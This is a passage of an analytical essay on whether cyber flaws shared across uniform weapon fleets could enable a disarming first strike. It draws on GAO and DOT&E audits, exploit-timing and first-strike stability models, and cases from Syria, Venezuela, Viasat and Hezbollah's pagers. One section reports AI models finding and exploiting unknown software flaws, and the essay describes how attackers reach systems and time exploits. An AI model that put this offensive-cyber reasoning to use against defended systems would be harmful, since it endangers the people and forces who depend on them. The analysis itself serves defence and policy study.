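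Contracts help explain why flaws survive from one test to the next. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) examined five programmes, which Defense Daily lists as a radar, an anti-jamming device, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three of the five contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the government signed them. The Pentagon warns in its own guidance that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it", since a contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies. GAO did find that the programmes had carried out or planned more cybersecurity tests during development than earlier ones had.

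GAO recommended that the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps give their programmes guidance on writing such requirements into contracts. The Army published its guidance in March 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish an instruction covering both the Navy and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal 2028, about seven and a half years after the recommendation. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 28 July, lists the Navy guidance among the matters that need his attention. The Pentagon then had 1,567 open GAO recommendations on all subjects, including 53 priorities. A missing contract clause makes it harder for the government to insist on a repair, though it does not prove that a weapon has a flaw.

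GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, is the most recent broad review and covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. It reports when programmes hold their cybersecurity tests but not how many flaws they find. Fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed the recommended cybersecurity assessments before the decisions those assessments should inform. Among programmes on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, 4 of 19 had completed their assessments on time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. The share fell from 25 to 21 per cent, but it would have risen to 26 per cent if one more of the 19 had done so, so the figures are better evidence of a persistently low rate than of a decline.

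The B-52 bomber shows how late testing can affect a uniform force. The Air Force plans to fit the same new radar to all 76 B-52s, which carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, and to hold two key cybersecurity tests after production has begun. The guidance in force at the time of GAO's review recommended holding such tests during development, when repairs are easier. Programme officials consider the overall risk acceptable because the radar is a mature design that some fighters already use. The fighters' experience with the radar will help if their testers and crews have already found the important flaws; otherwise, the bombers and fighters may share them. A separate programme to replace the B-52's engines also plans two cybersecurity tests after production starts.

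DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assessed whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would meet in combat and judged that six could, four could not and two could in part. Vulnerability to cyberattack was the main reason for the poor results. The pass rate was higher than in the previous nine years, when 40 of 132 systems, or 30 per cent, passed. But the sample was small, and if the true pass rate were still 30 per cent, six or more out of 12 would pass by chance about one time in eight. The figures also cannot be compared directly with GAO's "nearly all", because they cover physical attack and jamming as well as hacking. The office again listed networks and subsystems that were off limits to testers.

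If the number of reported flaws falls in the next few years, the reason may be that fewer people are looking for them. Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts linked to the test office in 2025, and GAO found that the cuts limited how widely and deeply the office could check weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), some of the remaining staff now oversee more programmes, or programmes in fields they do not know well. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a related concern that middle-tier weapons may reach troops faster than the office can examine them.

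### The Army's warning about its new command network

In September 2025 an Army official who reviews software for security wrote an internal memo about the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a network meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir and other firms. In the memo, which Reuters reported that October, the official called the system "very high risk" and wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

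The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of the normal process of finding and fixing weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but the prototype also ran other companies' applications. An early prototype is the best place to find mistakes, and a list of several hundred possible vulnerabilities may contain few that an enemy could use.

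Even so, a flaw in this network could affect a whole division, including units whose other equipment differs. An intruder who could read or alter what everyone on it saw might do more harm than one who broke into a single vehicle. The public accounts do not establish how much of this an intruder could have done, or how the units would have fought with the network turned off.

### From a flaw in one weapon to a flaw in a force

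In this record, testers who looked for serious flaws usually found them. A rival considering a disarming strike needs a rarer kind of flaw, one that stops most of the owner's units at once.

The programmes in these reports are not a random sample. GAO chose its nine programme offices to include every service and weapons with many connections, and it warns that the results do not generalise. It also concentrated on very expensive systems. In 2018 it defined a major programme as one expected to cost more than $480 million to develop or $2.79 billion to buy, in 2014 dollars. A fleet of 5,000 drones at $50,000 each would cost $250 million to buy. These audits may therefore be least informative about the cheap, numerous and nearly identical weapons that best fit the argument. The security of those weapons could be worse, because their makers work quickly and cheaply, or better, because simpler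 machines have fewer parts to attack.

Much of the information needed to determine how often serious flaws are found is secret. GAO does not name the weapons in its 2018 examples, and it notes that each example comes from one system and that engineers may have fixed the flaw before the weapon entered service. Outsiders therefore cannot check what kind of system testers took control of in a day, or whether it is in use today.

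Auditors also rarely say how many copies of a weapon have the same flaw. The unencrypted messages were probably part of the design, in which case every copy would send them. The nine-second password might have come from the factory, or one administrator might have chosen it. The alarm that was always red could have been caused by faulty equipment on every unit or by the settings at one site. A rival that found a flaw shared by every copy might be able to use it against a whole fleet, while a password badly chosen by one administrator might give access to only one battery.

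A flaw in every copy of a weapon is not enough by itself to make a disarming strike possible. Testers try to show that they can get into one unit and affect it, under supervision and with a plan for restoring it. They do not try to stop a thousand units in the same hour, keep them stopped while bombers cross a strait, or prove beforehand that the attack will work. A mission-critical flaw stops one system, and the owner may still have other ways to do the same job. In 2018, the Pentagon had only begun to study this wider question, by including cyberattacks in large exercises for two types of mission.

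Audits can also make weapons look more secure than they are. DOT&E told GAO that longer tests generally find more vulnerabilities than shorter ones, and some assessments left out whole categories of attack. A weapon that passes a two-week test may still have a flaw that an opponent would find in a year. The owner of a uniform force has good reason to assume that some serious flaws remain, but little basis for estimating the chance that one of them could be used to disarm the force.

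### AI systems that look for flaws

Until recently, searching for unknown flaws required scarce skills, which is one reason the red teams were always short of staff. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it.

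Anthropic also tested how well Mythos Preview could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits. Over several hundred attempts, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These were Anthropic's own results, and outsiders could check few of the newly discovered flaws at first because most were unpatched and Anthropic was withholding the details.

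The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview, which solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is better evidence of the model's ability to find and combine weaknesses than of its chance against an alert opponent. However, some crews ignored their alarms in GAO's tests, which suggests that real defenders are not always alert.

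OpenAI, another American developer, went further on 1 September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product's capability, not a measured rate of success. OpenAI restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

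In these results, the models worked on widely available software and on networks that the testers had built, not on weapon systems. To use a model in the same way against a weapon, an opponent would usually first have to steal the weapon's code or capture a working copy. Governments may have secretly tried such models on their own weapons. The results are still relevant because GAO reported in 2018 that many weapons contain commercial and open-source software and inherit its vulnerabilities. A flaw like the one in OpenBSD could therefore end up in a weapon even if its makers did nothing unusual. There is no public information on how often that happens, or on whether the flaw would stop the weapon or only affect a minor function.

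Defenders can use the same tools, and they start with some advantages. The owner of a weapon has its source code, its design documents and as many copies as it wants to test, all of which an enemy would have to obtain. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before others found them. An armed force could likewise use a model to look for flaws in each new version of its drones before deploying it.

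Finding a flaw benefits the weapon's owner only when the repair is installed. A model may find a flaw in an afternoon, but if engineers need months to test a patch and a unit has to return to base to receive it, the weapon remains exposed for most of that time. The danger may even rise for a while. GAO pointed out in 2018 that makers of commercial components usually announce their patches publicly, which shows attackers where to look. An opponent with a capable model could work out what a patch corrects and look for the same flaw in weapons that have not yet received it.

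## What an attacker needs besides a flaw

Unlike GAO's testers, the rival across the strait would have no help from the weapons' owner. It would have to get its exploit into drones and batteries that the owner guards, keep the owner from noticing, and choose a time when the gain would be worth a war. Its leaders would also want to know beforehand that the effect would spread widely enough and last long enough.

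### Reaching the systems

A nuclear planner needs to know what a target is, where it is, how much blast it can withstand and what defends it. A cyberattack takes far more intelligence, because without that intelligence the weapon can't reach its target. Austin Long's *A cyber SIOP?*, named after the American nuclear war plan of the Cold War, explains that planners have to identify the target's weaknesses, write a program that exploits them and find a route into the network. Its example is an air-defence system whose sites exchange data over dedicated fibre-optic cable and encrypted microwave links. An attacker would need a sample of the system's code, and might also have to slip altered hardware into the cable network or the radars, physically destroy some sites, and send signals into the microwave links from specially equipped aircraft.

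Some samples are easy to get. Long points out that Greece, a NATO ally, owns Russian S-300 air-defence missiles, so American engineers could easily study the export version. They are unlikely ever to get a Russian intercontinental missile. Small drones should be easier to get than either, since many crash on the enemy's side of the front.

The attacker still has to deliver the exploit. A drone in a crate with its battery removed cannot receive anything by radio. To stop thousands of units in the same hour, the attacker needs either a channel that reaches all of them, such as the update server, or code planted earlier, perhaps at the factory. Isolated networks can contain even a broad attack. In 2012 Iranian hackers got into 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco but did not harm its critical infrastructure, which ran on separate networks (Axelrod and Iliev, *Timing of cyber conflict*,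 2014).

All this takes time. Long expects that attackers could sometimes take only days to get into commercial systems that are always connected to the outside world. For air defences and similar military targets, he thinks that preparing a new attack during a crisis may be impossible, so the attacker must already have access. In 2011 American officials considered using cyberattacks against air defences in Libya and for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. They rejected the idea, partly because preparation would have taken too long and partly because they had other ways to deal with the radars. Since Long wrote in 2017, AI systems that find flaws quickly have shortened some of the work, but an attacker still needs a way into the enemy's network.

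### Keeping the access secret

Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, remained undetected for 17 months. According to Axelrod and Iliev, it used four previously unknown flaws, one of which let it spread from a flash drive. It sped up some centrifuges in short bursts that damaged but didn't destroy them, and it kept the control panel from showing the change. About 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges went out of service, and Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months. Slow sabotage like this can pass for ordinary breakdowns, but a disarming strike has to stay hidden until the chosen hour and will be obvious to everyone afterward.

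The more drones an attacker infects, the harder it is to keep the infection secret. Suppose the rival has planted code in the owner's drones, and each infected drone has a one in 1,000 chance per month (an invented figure) of exposing it, perhaps because a technician notices an odd reading. With ten infected drones, the code has a 99 per cent chance of staying hidden for a month and a 94 per cent chance of staying hidden for six. With 1,000, the chances fall to 37 per cent and about a quarter of one per cent. This calculation assumes that each drone's chance of exposing the code is independent of the others. The size of the fleet would matter less if only one rare kind of inspection could expose the code.

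A rival that holds back its exploit and plants nothing in advance avoids this risk. But it must then open a route to every unit when it attacks, and routes that existed a month earlier may no longer exist.

A rival whose intrusion is discovered can lose the exploit and also provoke the owner. Long warns that an owner who finds intruders in its national command systems could be extremely provoked, even if the intruders have done no damage. The rival cannot use the exploit as a threat either, since the owner could start looking for the flaw as soon as it heard the threat.

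### Acting at the right moment

An intrusion prepared in peacetime is most likely to work at the start of a war. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a "cyber effectiveness window" that closes once fighting begins, because damage alters the enemy's networks and the enemy switches to settings reserved for wartime. A rival that intends to use its exploit in a war therefore has good reason to use it in the opening hours. Before a war, its leaders must decide how long to hold an exploit that may stop working at any time.

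Robert Axelrod, a political scientist known for his work on cooperation, and Rumen Iliev built a simple model of this choice. Each year the holder of an exploit sees what is at stake in the current situation, but knows only how likely various stakes are in later years. It can use the exploit now or wait. Four quantities matter:

- *V* is the value of holding the exploit.
- *w* is the discount factor, which makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain today.
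- *P*, for persistence, is the chance that the exploit still works next year if the holder does not use it.
- *S*, for stealth, is the chance that it still works next year if the holder does use it.

If the holder uses the exploit when the stakes are *s*, it gains *s* now and has a chance *S* of still holding the exploit next year, which is worth *wSV* today. If it waits, it gains nothing now and has the better chance *P*, worth *wPV*. It should use the exploit when

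s + wSV ≥ wPV, or s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold, *T*. Axelrod and Iliev get the same answer by comparing the value of every possible policy to find the best threshold.

They let a die decide the stakes, so that each year has an equal chance of bringing stakes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Take *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.2, meaning that an exploit has one chance in five of surviving its own use. If the exploit keeps well, with *P* = 0.9, consider the policy of using it on a 4 or more. Half the rolls qualify, and they average 5, so

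V = ½(5 + 0.18V) + ½(0.81V) = 2.5 + 0.495V,

which gives *V* = 4.95. The threshold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.95, or about 3.1, so a 3 is not quite enough and the holder waits for a 4. If *P* is only 0.5, the best policy is to act on a 2 or more. The value falls to 4.30 and the threshold to 0.9 × 0.3 × 4.30, or about 1.2.

| The holder uses the exploit on | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
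| Any roll | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 or more | 4.66 | **4.30** |
| 3 or more | 4.92 | 4.11 |
| 4 or more | **4.95** | 3.65 |
| 5 or more | 4.58 | 2.86 |
| 6 only | 3.39 | 1.68 |

The chance that the holder acts in the first year rises from 50 to 83 per cent, though the dispute has not changed. The attacker also faces a use-it-or-lose-it problem. If *P* drops to *S*, the threshold is zero and the holder should use the exploit at once, whatever the stakes.

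Stealth has the opposite effect from persistence. Someone who expects to use an exploit repeatedly, as a spy might, has little reason to save it. With *P* fixed at 0.8, Axelrod and Iliev's best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as *S* rises from 0.1 to 0.7. An exploit that grounds an air force will probably work only once, so its *S* is low and its holder has more reason to wait. The holder also has more reason to wait when the highest stakes are rare but enormous. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which is closer to international politics, the holder with *P* = 0.9 waits for one of the top two faces instead of the top three.

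In 2014 there was some evidence that exploits remain usable when held in reserve. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that over three years, only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers had a second, independent discoverer. They predicted that more effort spent on finding flaws would make unused exploits less likely to last, and so make holders act sooner. AI systems that search for flaws greatly increase that effort. By the same logic, an owner that repairs its drones faster shortens the rival's opportunity but gives the rival more reason to act quickly.

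The model has serious gaps. An academic writing on a University of Kent blog objected that the model's users have to guess some of the probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that it defines stakes vaguely, treats next year's stakes as unrelated to this year's and leaves out losses. In the simplest version of their own model, where gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a fixed rate, the holder should use the weapon immediately or never. When they let the gains rise and fall at random over ten time steps, the best moment was usually the last step if the swings were small and a step near the beginning if they were large.

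The die game leaves out losses, and this matters most for a disarming strike. Even a roll of 1 is a gain in the game, but a rival that grounded the owner's drones over a trivial quarrel would have started a war for almost nothing. Subtracting 3 from the payoff of every use roughly accounts for the losses from war. The holder with *P* = 0.9 then waits for a roll of at least 5, and the holder with *P* = 0.5 waits for at least 4. Both wait for higher stakes than they would without these losses, but the holder whose exploit is more perishable still acts sooner. If the losses exceed the highest stakes, neither acts.

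Governments may not calculate this well. Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to China's sudden halt of rare-earth exports in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China controlled 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports and could probably have kept that hold for many years. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers so that China could not do it again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used its leverage too early. A rival might likewise use an exploit that it would have been wiser to save.

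### Knowing beforehand that it will work

During the Cold War, an analyst with a slide rule could estimate whether a missile would destroy its target from the missile's accuracy and the target's hardness. Geist (2015) explains in *Deterrence Stability in the Cyber Age* that nobody can do this for a cyberattack, because the result depends on how the parts of a network rely on each other and on the state of each part when the attack begins. An attacker may get much of this wrong, and one well-timed patch can make a carefully prepared attack useless. Lindsay adds that engineers can test a standard nuclear warhead on a range or simulate it precisely, while nearly every cyber operation needs custom work for its target.

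The rival can test its exploit on captured drones. Suppose it has captured 20 of the owner's drones and the exploit stops all 20. If these were a random sample from a mixed fleet, the rival could conclude with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the exploit works on at least 86 per cent of the drones. To disable 950 drones out of 1,000, it needs an exploit that works on 95 per cent of them, and to conclude that with the same confidence it would have to test 59 without a failure. A perfectly uniform fleet would require only one test, which is the strongest reason why uniformity might tempt an attacker. But captured drones are never a random sample, because they are the ones that flew and crashed. Some of them crashed months ago, and the drones in the owner's hangars may have newer software.

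Tests on copies also leave out the owner's people. The rival can measure in its laboratory how long a drone stays down when nobody touches it, but not how quickly a frightened maintenance crew would reload the software or how many batteries would go on firing under manual control. The rival could learn more by attacking one real battery for a few minutes. Some operators in GAO's tests mistook an attack for a routine crash, so a trial might go unnoticed, but if the owner did notice, the rival would probably lose the exploit. The rival would also learn little from one battery about how several hundred would respond if attacked at once, and it could fully test that on the real force only by carrying out the disarming attack.

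Doubt would continue into the first minutes of the war. Long imagines an officer telling pilots to fly toward air defences that look intact in every photograph, and assuring them that hackers have switched the defences off. The defender might be faking the failure to lure the aircraft into an ambush. Long therefore thinks an attacker needs a second, independent source, such as an aircraft that listens for radar signals, to confirm that the radars have stopped. Such an aircraft can detect that a radar is silent, but its crew cannot tell how long it will stay silent.

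Geist concludes that only a very desperate or foolhardy enemy would attempt the largest cyberattacks, because no other enemy could be confident enough of success. Lindsay, however, lists the attacker's overconfidence among possible routes to nuclear escalation and notes that false optimism is a common cause of war. Both can be right about different situations. An exploit gives leaders at peace a reason to attack only if they are nearly certain of disarming the opponent, but leaders who have already decided on war can accept an exploit that may fail, provided their plan does not depend on it.

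### Blinding air defences in Syria and Venezuela

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert, and Syria's air defences did not stop them. Lindsay, citing a blog post in the trade magazine Aviation Week, writes that the Israelis "reportedly" used cyber operations to disable those defences. Other trade-press accounts compared the raid to Suter, an American programme. Long quotes a description of Suter as beaming signals into an enemy's antennas to insert false data or malicious code into the computers connected to them.

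If the reports are right, the attack disabled much or all of a national radar network for the length of one raid, with no sign of lasting damage. The evidence is poor, because Israel acknowledged the bombing only in 2018 and did not confirm any cyberattack. Ordinary jamming, a low approach and bombs on a radar site could explain much of what happened. Whatever the method, Israel needed a gap in the radar cover only to reach one building, and Syria still had its missiles, aircraft and army the next morning.

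American officials have been more open about Venezuela. On 3 January 2026, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas supported by more than 150 aircraft. Fox News' *Inside the lightning US strike that overwhelmed Venezuela’s defenses and seized Maduro* reported that, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies had begun "layering different effects" as the helicopters approached the coast. President Trump credited the blackout in Caracas to "a certain expertise that we have". Newsmax's *Venezuela Strikes Show Power of US Cyber Warfare* (2026) reported that the Pentagon declined to give specifics, though the monitoring group NetBlocks recorded a loss of internet connections in the city at about the time the power failed.

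The most detailed account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the New York Times. Verkkouutiset's *Kyberaseet lamauttivat ilmatorjunnan helikopterien tieltä* relays their account that a cyberattack cut power in most of the capital for a few minutes and near Maduro's location for up to 36 hours. Cyberweapons also interfered with air-defence radars, and the Venezuelans apparently did not detect the helicopters before they arrived. However, some of the country's Russian-supplied air defences seem to have been in storage after years of poor maintenance.

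It is therefore hard to say how much the hacking contributed. Caine said that aircraft also used weapons to dismantle and disable the air defences, and Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Fox News, "We don't really know what cyber did". Hackers may have helped most before the raid. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that cyber operations had built the "flawless intelligence picture" that let troops find Maduro within four minutes of landing (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). Ellis was praising his own agency at a conference, but cyber operators spend most of their time spying, and spying does not depend on a thousand machines failing together.

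Some of the interference may not have been hacking. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Space Force had used electromagnetic-warfare systems to create a "bubble of protection" for the Caracas raid, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Fuerza Espacial de EE.UU revela las armas utilizadas en Venezuela* (2026). Its crews had taken the same kind of equipment abroad to support operations in Iran. Electromagnetic warfare includes jamming, which doesn't require a flaw in the enemy's software and lasts only as long as the transmitter is on. The report is good evidence that the Space Force supported the war with Iran, but not that anyone disabled Iranian weapons with an exploit.

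### Disabling thousands of devices at once

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, more closely resembles a common-mode failure. Early on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the company's KA-SAT satellite. According to Viasat's account, published that March, the intruders entered through a badly configured remote-access device and moved to the network that managed the modems. From there they sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The attack did not harm the satellite or affect government customers whose service Viasat managed directly.

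Recovery took weeks for many users, and by the end of March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The attack also spread well beyond Ukraine. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running.

The technical evidence is good, and the European Union, Britain and the United States all blamed Russia. The military effect is less certain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said in March 2022 that there had been "a really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. That September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him, and that the army relied mainly on land lines and used the satellite link as a back-up. Ukrainian officials had reasons both to stress the harm and to play it down, but the army went on to stop the advance on Kyiv. The hackers met nearly every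 requirement in this section. They had a shared channel, kept their access secret and struck within an hour of the best possible moment, but the modems were not essential enough to the force that Russia wanted to defeat.

Israel attacked Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, through devices that its members carried in their pockets. Israeli agents had hidden explosives in pagers and walkie-talkies before Hezbollah bought them, so the shared flaw was in the hardware and came from the supplier. A Lebanese security source told Reuters that Hezbollah had ordered about 5,000 of the pagers. On 17 September 2024 thousands of them exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria, and the walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed roughly 40 people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000.

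Hezbollah could stop using the devices within a day, but replacing the injured would take longer. A senior Hezbollah official told Reuters that the explosions had put 1,500 fighters out of action, many of them blinded or without hands. Hezbollah had 40,000 to 50,000 fighters, according to an estimate for the American Congress, so between 3 and 4 per cent were out of action. Israel began a huge bombing campaign on 23 September and killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, four days later. Hezbollah kept firing rockets at Israel until the ceasefire in late November. The fear and confusion after the explosions may have done more military harm than the injuries did, but nobody has measured their effect separately from that of the bombing.

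The timing of the pager attack is the best evidence that an attacker can feel the pressure described in Axelrod and Iliev's model. Axios reported that Israel had intended to save the pagers for the opening of an all-out war but used them early because officials feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the secret. An American official described Israel's reasoning as "a use it or lose it moment". In the model, *S* was close to zero from the start because a pager explodes only once. Suspicion within Hezbollah then suddenly brought *P* down toward the same level, which lowered the threshold for using the pagers. Prime Minister Netanyahu later acknowledged that he had approved the operation, but the account of the timing rests on unnamed officials, who may have wanted to explain why Washington had received no warning.

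### Disarming an opponent or helping an attack

None of these operations disarmed the opponent. The Venezuela raid came closest because Venezuelan forces barely interfered, but the United States wanted one man and had little to fear from retaliation. In Syria and Venezuela, the attackers sent aircraft that could bomb radars if the hacking failed. Russia had spent months massing troops before the attack on the modems. Israel and Hezbollah had already been exchanging fire for almost a year. In each case, the attacker seems to have decided to use force before the cyberattack or sabotage, and the exploit made that force easier or safer to use.

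The pagers are the hardest to fit into this pattern. Israel and Hezbollah were already fighting, but both had kept the conflict limited for months, and the full air campaign began only six days after the explosions. If the reports about discovery are accurate, a perishable weapon helped determine when the conflict became much larger, and it did not have to be capable of disarming Hezbollah to do so.

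Four operations are too few to rule out a strike that depends on an exploit from the start. Successful attacks are also more likely to become public than failed attacks or exploits that a government holds back, so such weapons may be less reliable than they appear from the record. But they may have a greater effect on a more automated force than they did in these cases. Ukrainian officers could use land lines, and most of Hezbollah's fighters still had working rifles and rockets. A state that had replaced many of its crews with drones running one program would have fewer people to fall back on, and no such force is publicly known to have faced this kind of attack.

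## When a rival would gain by striking first

Israel, Russia and the United States had mostly decided to use force before they used their exploits. The rival across the strait is still at peace, so its leaders must judge whether a chance to disarm the owner is worth starting a war. Their decision depends partly on whether they fear, like Schelling's householder, that the other side is about to shoot. A short calculation can quantify that fear.

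### How sure the rival has to be

Let *p* be the rival's chance of disarming the owner in a surprise attack. If the attack succeeds, the rival gains *W*. If it fails, the owner retaliates and the rival loses *L*. If the rival waits, its prospects are worth *V*, which is zero if it expects the present peace to last. On average an attack is worth *pW* − (1 − *p*)*L*, so the rival does better by attacking when

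pW − (1 − p)L > V, or p > (L + V)/(W + L).

Suppose that the rival values control of the strait at 10 and a failed attack at −100 (both figures are invented). If it expects peace, it gains by striking only when its chance of success is above 100/110, or 0.91. Now suppose its leaders see a 30 per cent chance that the owner will attack first, which they also value at −100. Waiting is then worth −30, and the threshold for striking falls to 70/110, or 0.64, although the exploit and the value of the strait have not changed.

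In the earlier comparison, the rival had a 0.8 chance of disabling a uniform force and a 0.41 chance of disabling one with four independent types.

| Value of waiting (V) | Chance of success needed | Uniform force (0.8) | Four independent types (0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.95 | Wait | Wait |
| 0 | 0.91 | Wait | Wait |
| −30 | 0.64 | Attack | Wait |
| −60 | 0.36 | Attack | Attack |

A rival that expects peace would attack neither force. A little fear is enough to put the uniform force at risk, because a 0.8 chance of success makes a strike worthwhile once *V* drops below −12. The force with four types stays safe until *V* reaches about −55. Greed has a weaker effect than fear. To lower the threshold for striking to 0.64 in a rival with no fear, the strait would have to be worth 57 instead of 10. A rival that values continued peace at more than 10 would not attack even if it were certain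 of success.

These results assume that any surviving type can retaliate in full, so one working type does the rival as much harm as four. That is roughly true of nuclear weapons, since a few could destroy the rival's largest cities, but much less true of drones. Suppose instead that each surviving quarter of the force inflicts a loss of 25 on the rival, which still has to disable all four quarters to win the strait. On average a fifth of the drones survive whether or not they are uniform, so the expected loss is 20 in both cases. An attack is then worth −12 against the uniform force and about −16 against the four types, and nearly the same amount of fear would lead the rival to attack either one. Variety protects the owner well only if a small remnant of its force could do terrible damage or win the battle.

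The formula also assumes that leaders care only about averages. Austin Long's *Deterrence* (RAND, 2008), a history of research on the subject, draws on experiments in which people avoided risks when they stood to gain and accepted them when they faced a loss. A rival for which waiting is worth −30 already faces a loss, so its leaders might gamble on a chance lower than 0.64.

### Counting both sides' incentives

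The threshold takes the rival's fear as given, but that fear depends on what the owner would gain by attacking. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at RAND, noticed a similar gap in American planning. Planners usually compared the losses the Soviet Union would suffer if it launched a nuclear attack with its losses if it left things as they were, which they set at zero. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir RAND published in 2008, Kent explains that this troubled him because Soviet leaders in a crisis might instead compare their losses from striking first with their losses from going second, multiplied by the chance that the Americans would attack. American leaders might be making the same comparison.

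In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) used this idea to compare nuclear forces. They calculated how many weapons each side would have left if the other struck first. The attacker would start with the targets that gave the best return, such as missile submarines in port, then move on to bombers on the ground, missiles in hardened silos and finally the areas where submarines patrol. It would use up some of its own weapons at each step.

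Kent and Thaler then turned the surviving weapons into damage, and the damage into a cost for each side:

C = D(own) + 0.3 × (1 − D(enemy)).

*D* is the share of a country's "value" destroyed, where value means its population, war industry, leadership and forces for use abroad. The second term counts damage that a country fails to inflict on its enemy, at less than a third of the weight of damage to itself. If each side destroys 70 per cent of the other's value, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. Each side has one cost for going first, C₁, and another for going second, C₂. The index of first-strike stability is the product of the two ratios:

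Index = (C₁/C₂ for side A) × (C₁/C₂ for side B).

The index is 1 if neither side can lower its cost by striking first, and 0 if one side could avoid the whole cost of the war by doing so.

Suppose that the owner and the rival can normally destroy 70 per cent of each other's value, but that the owner could destroy only 20 per cent after the rival used the flaw to attack it. The rival's cost is 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.29 if it goes first and 0.79 if it goes second, a ratio of 0.37. The owner's cost is 0.79 if it goes first and 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.94 if it goes second, a ratio of 0.84. The index is the product of the two ratios, 0.31. The owner also does slightly better by going first, even though it has no exploit to disarm the rival, because its drones would still work. If both forces had such a flaw, each side's ratio would be 0.29/0.94 and the index would fall to about 0.10.

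An exploit also uses up less of the attacker's force than the weapons Kent had in mind. A missile fired at a silo can't be used again, whereas a rival that stops the owner's drones by hacking still has all its own missiles and aircraft for a further attack.

Kent and his colleagues concluded that the superpowers' forces in 1988 were not unduly unstable. They also found that smaller arsenals would do little for stability and might harm it, because weapon types and basing mattered more than numbers. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), Kent and Thaler judged that nationwide missile defences would generally erode stability. Defences also matter across the strait, because they can stop retaliation more easily when a first strike has weakened it. If air defences cut the rival's loss in a failed attack from 100 to 40, a 0.8 chance of success would reach the threshold for attacking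 even if the rival did not fear being struck first.

Kent's reasoning about early alerts applies poorly to uniform forces. The RAND memoir recommends that leaders treat these alerts as stabilising, because submarines at sea and bombers ready on the runway are harder to destroy. But launching a drone does not protect it from a fault in its software, so putting a uniform force on alert may alarm the rival without making the force safer.

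Kent used the index to compare forces and did not claim it measured the likelihood of war. He left out stress, bad information and misjudgments of the enemy's intentions because he thought nobody could quantify them. The index also treats the damage each side would do as known. With an exploit, the main uncertainty is whether it will work at all, and only the threshold accounts for that.

### Why strong forces become tempting targets

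Jacquelyn Schneider's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016) gives a reason why the most capable forces may also be the most exposed. It divides armed forces into those that hardly use digital technology, such as Cuba's, those that use it but can fight without it, and those that depend on it. Schneider illustrates the effects of an upgrade with the SA-3, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile. Replacing its analogue radar with a digital one raises the advertised chance of hitting a target from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99. The new radar also exchanges data with other sites and takes less skill to operate. But it gives hackers a way in, and a crew that never learned how the radar works may not notice when someone tampers with it.

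Schneider calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox and argues that it tempts both sides to strike first. The weaker state expects to lose an ordinary war, so its best hope is to cripple the networks that make its opponent strong. The stronger state knows that it cannot fight well without those networks and may strike before it loses them.

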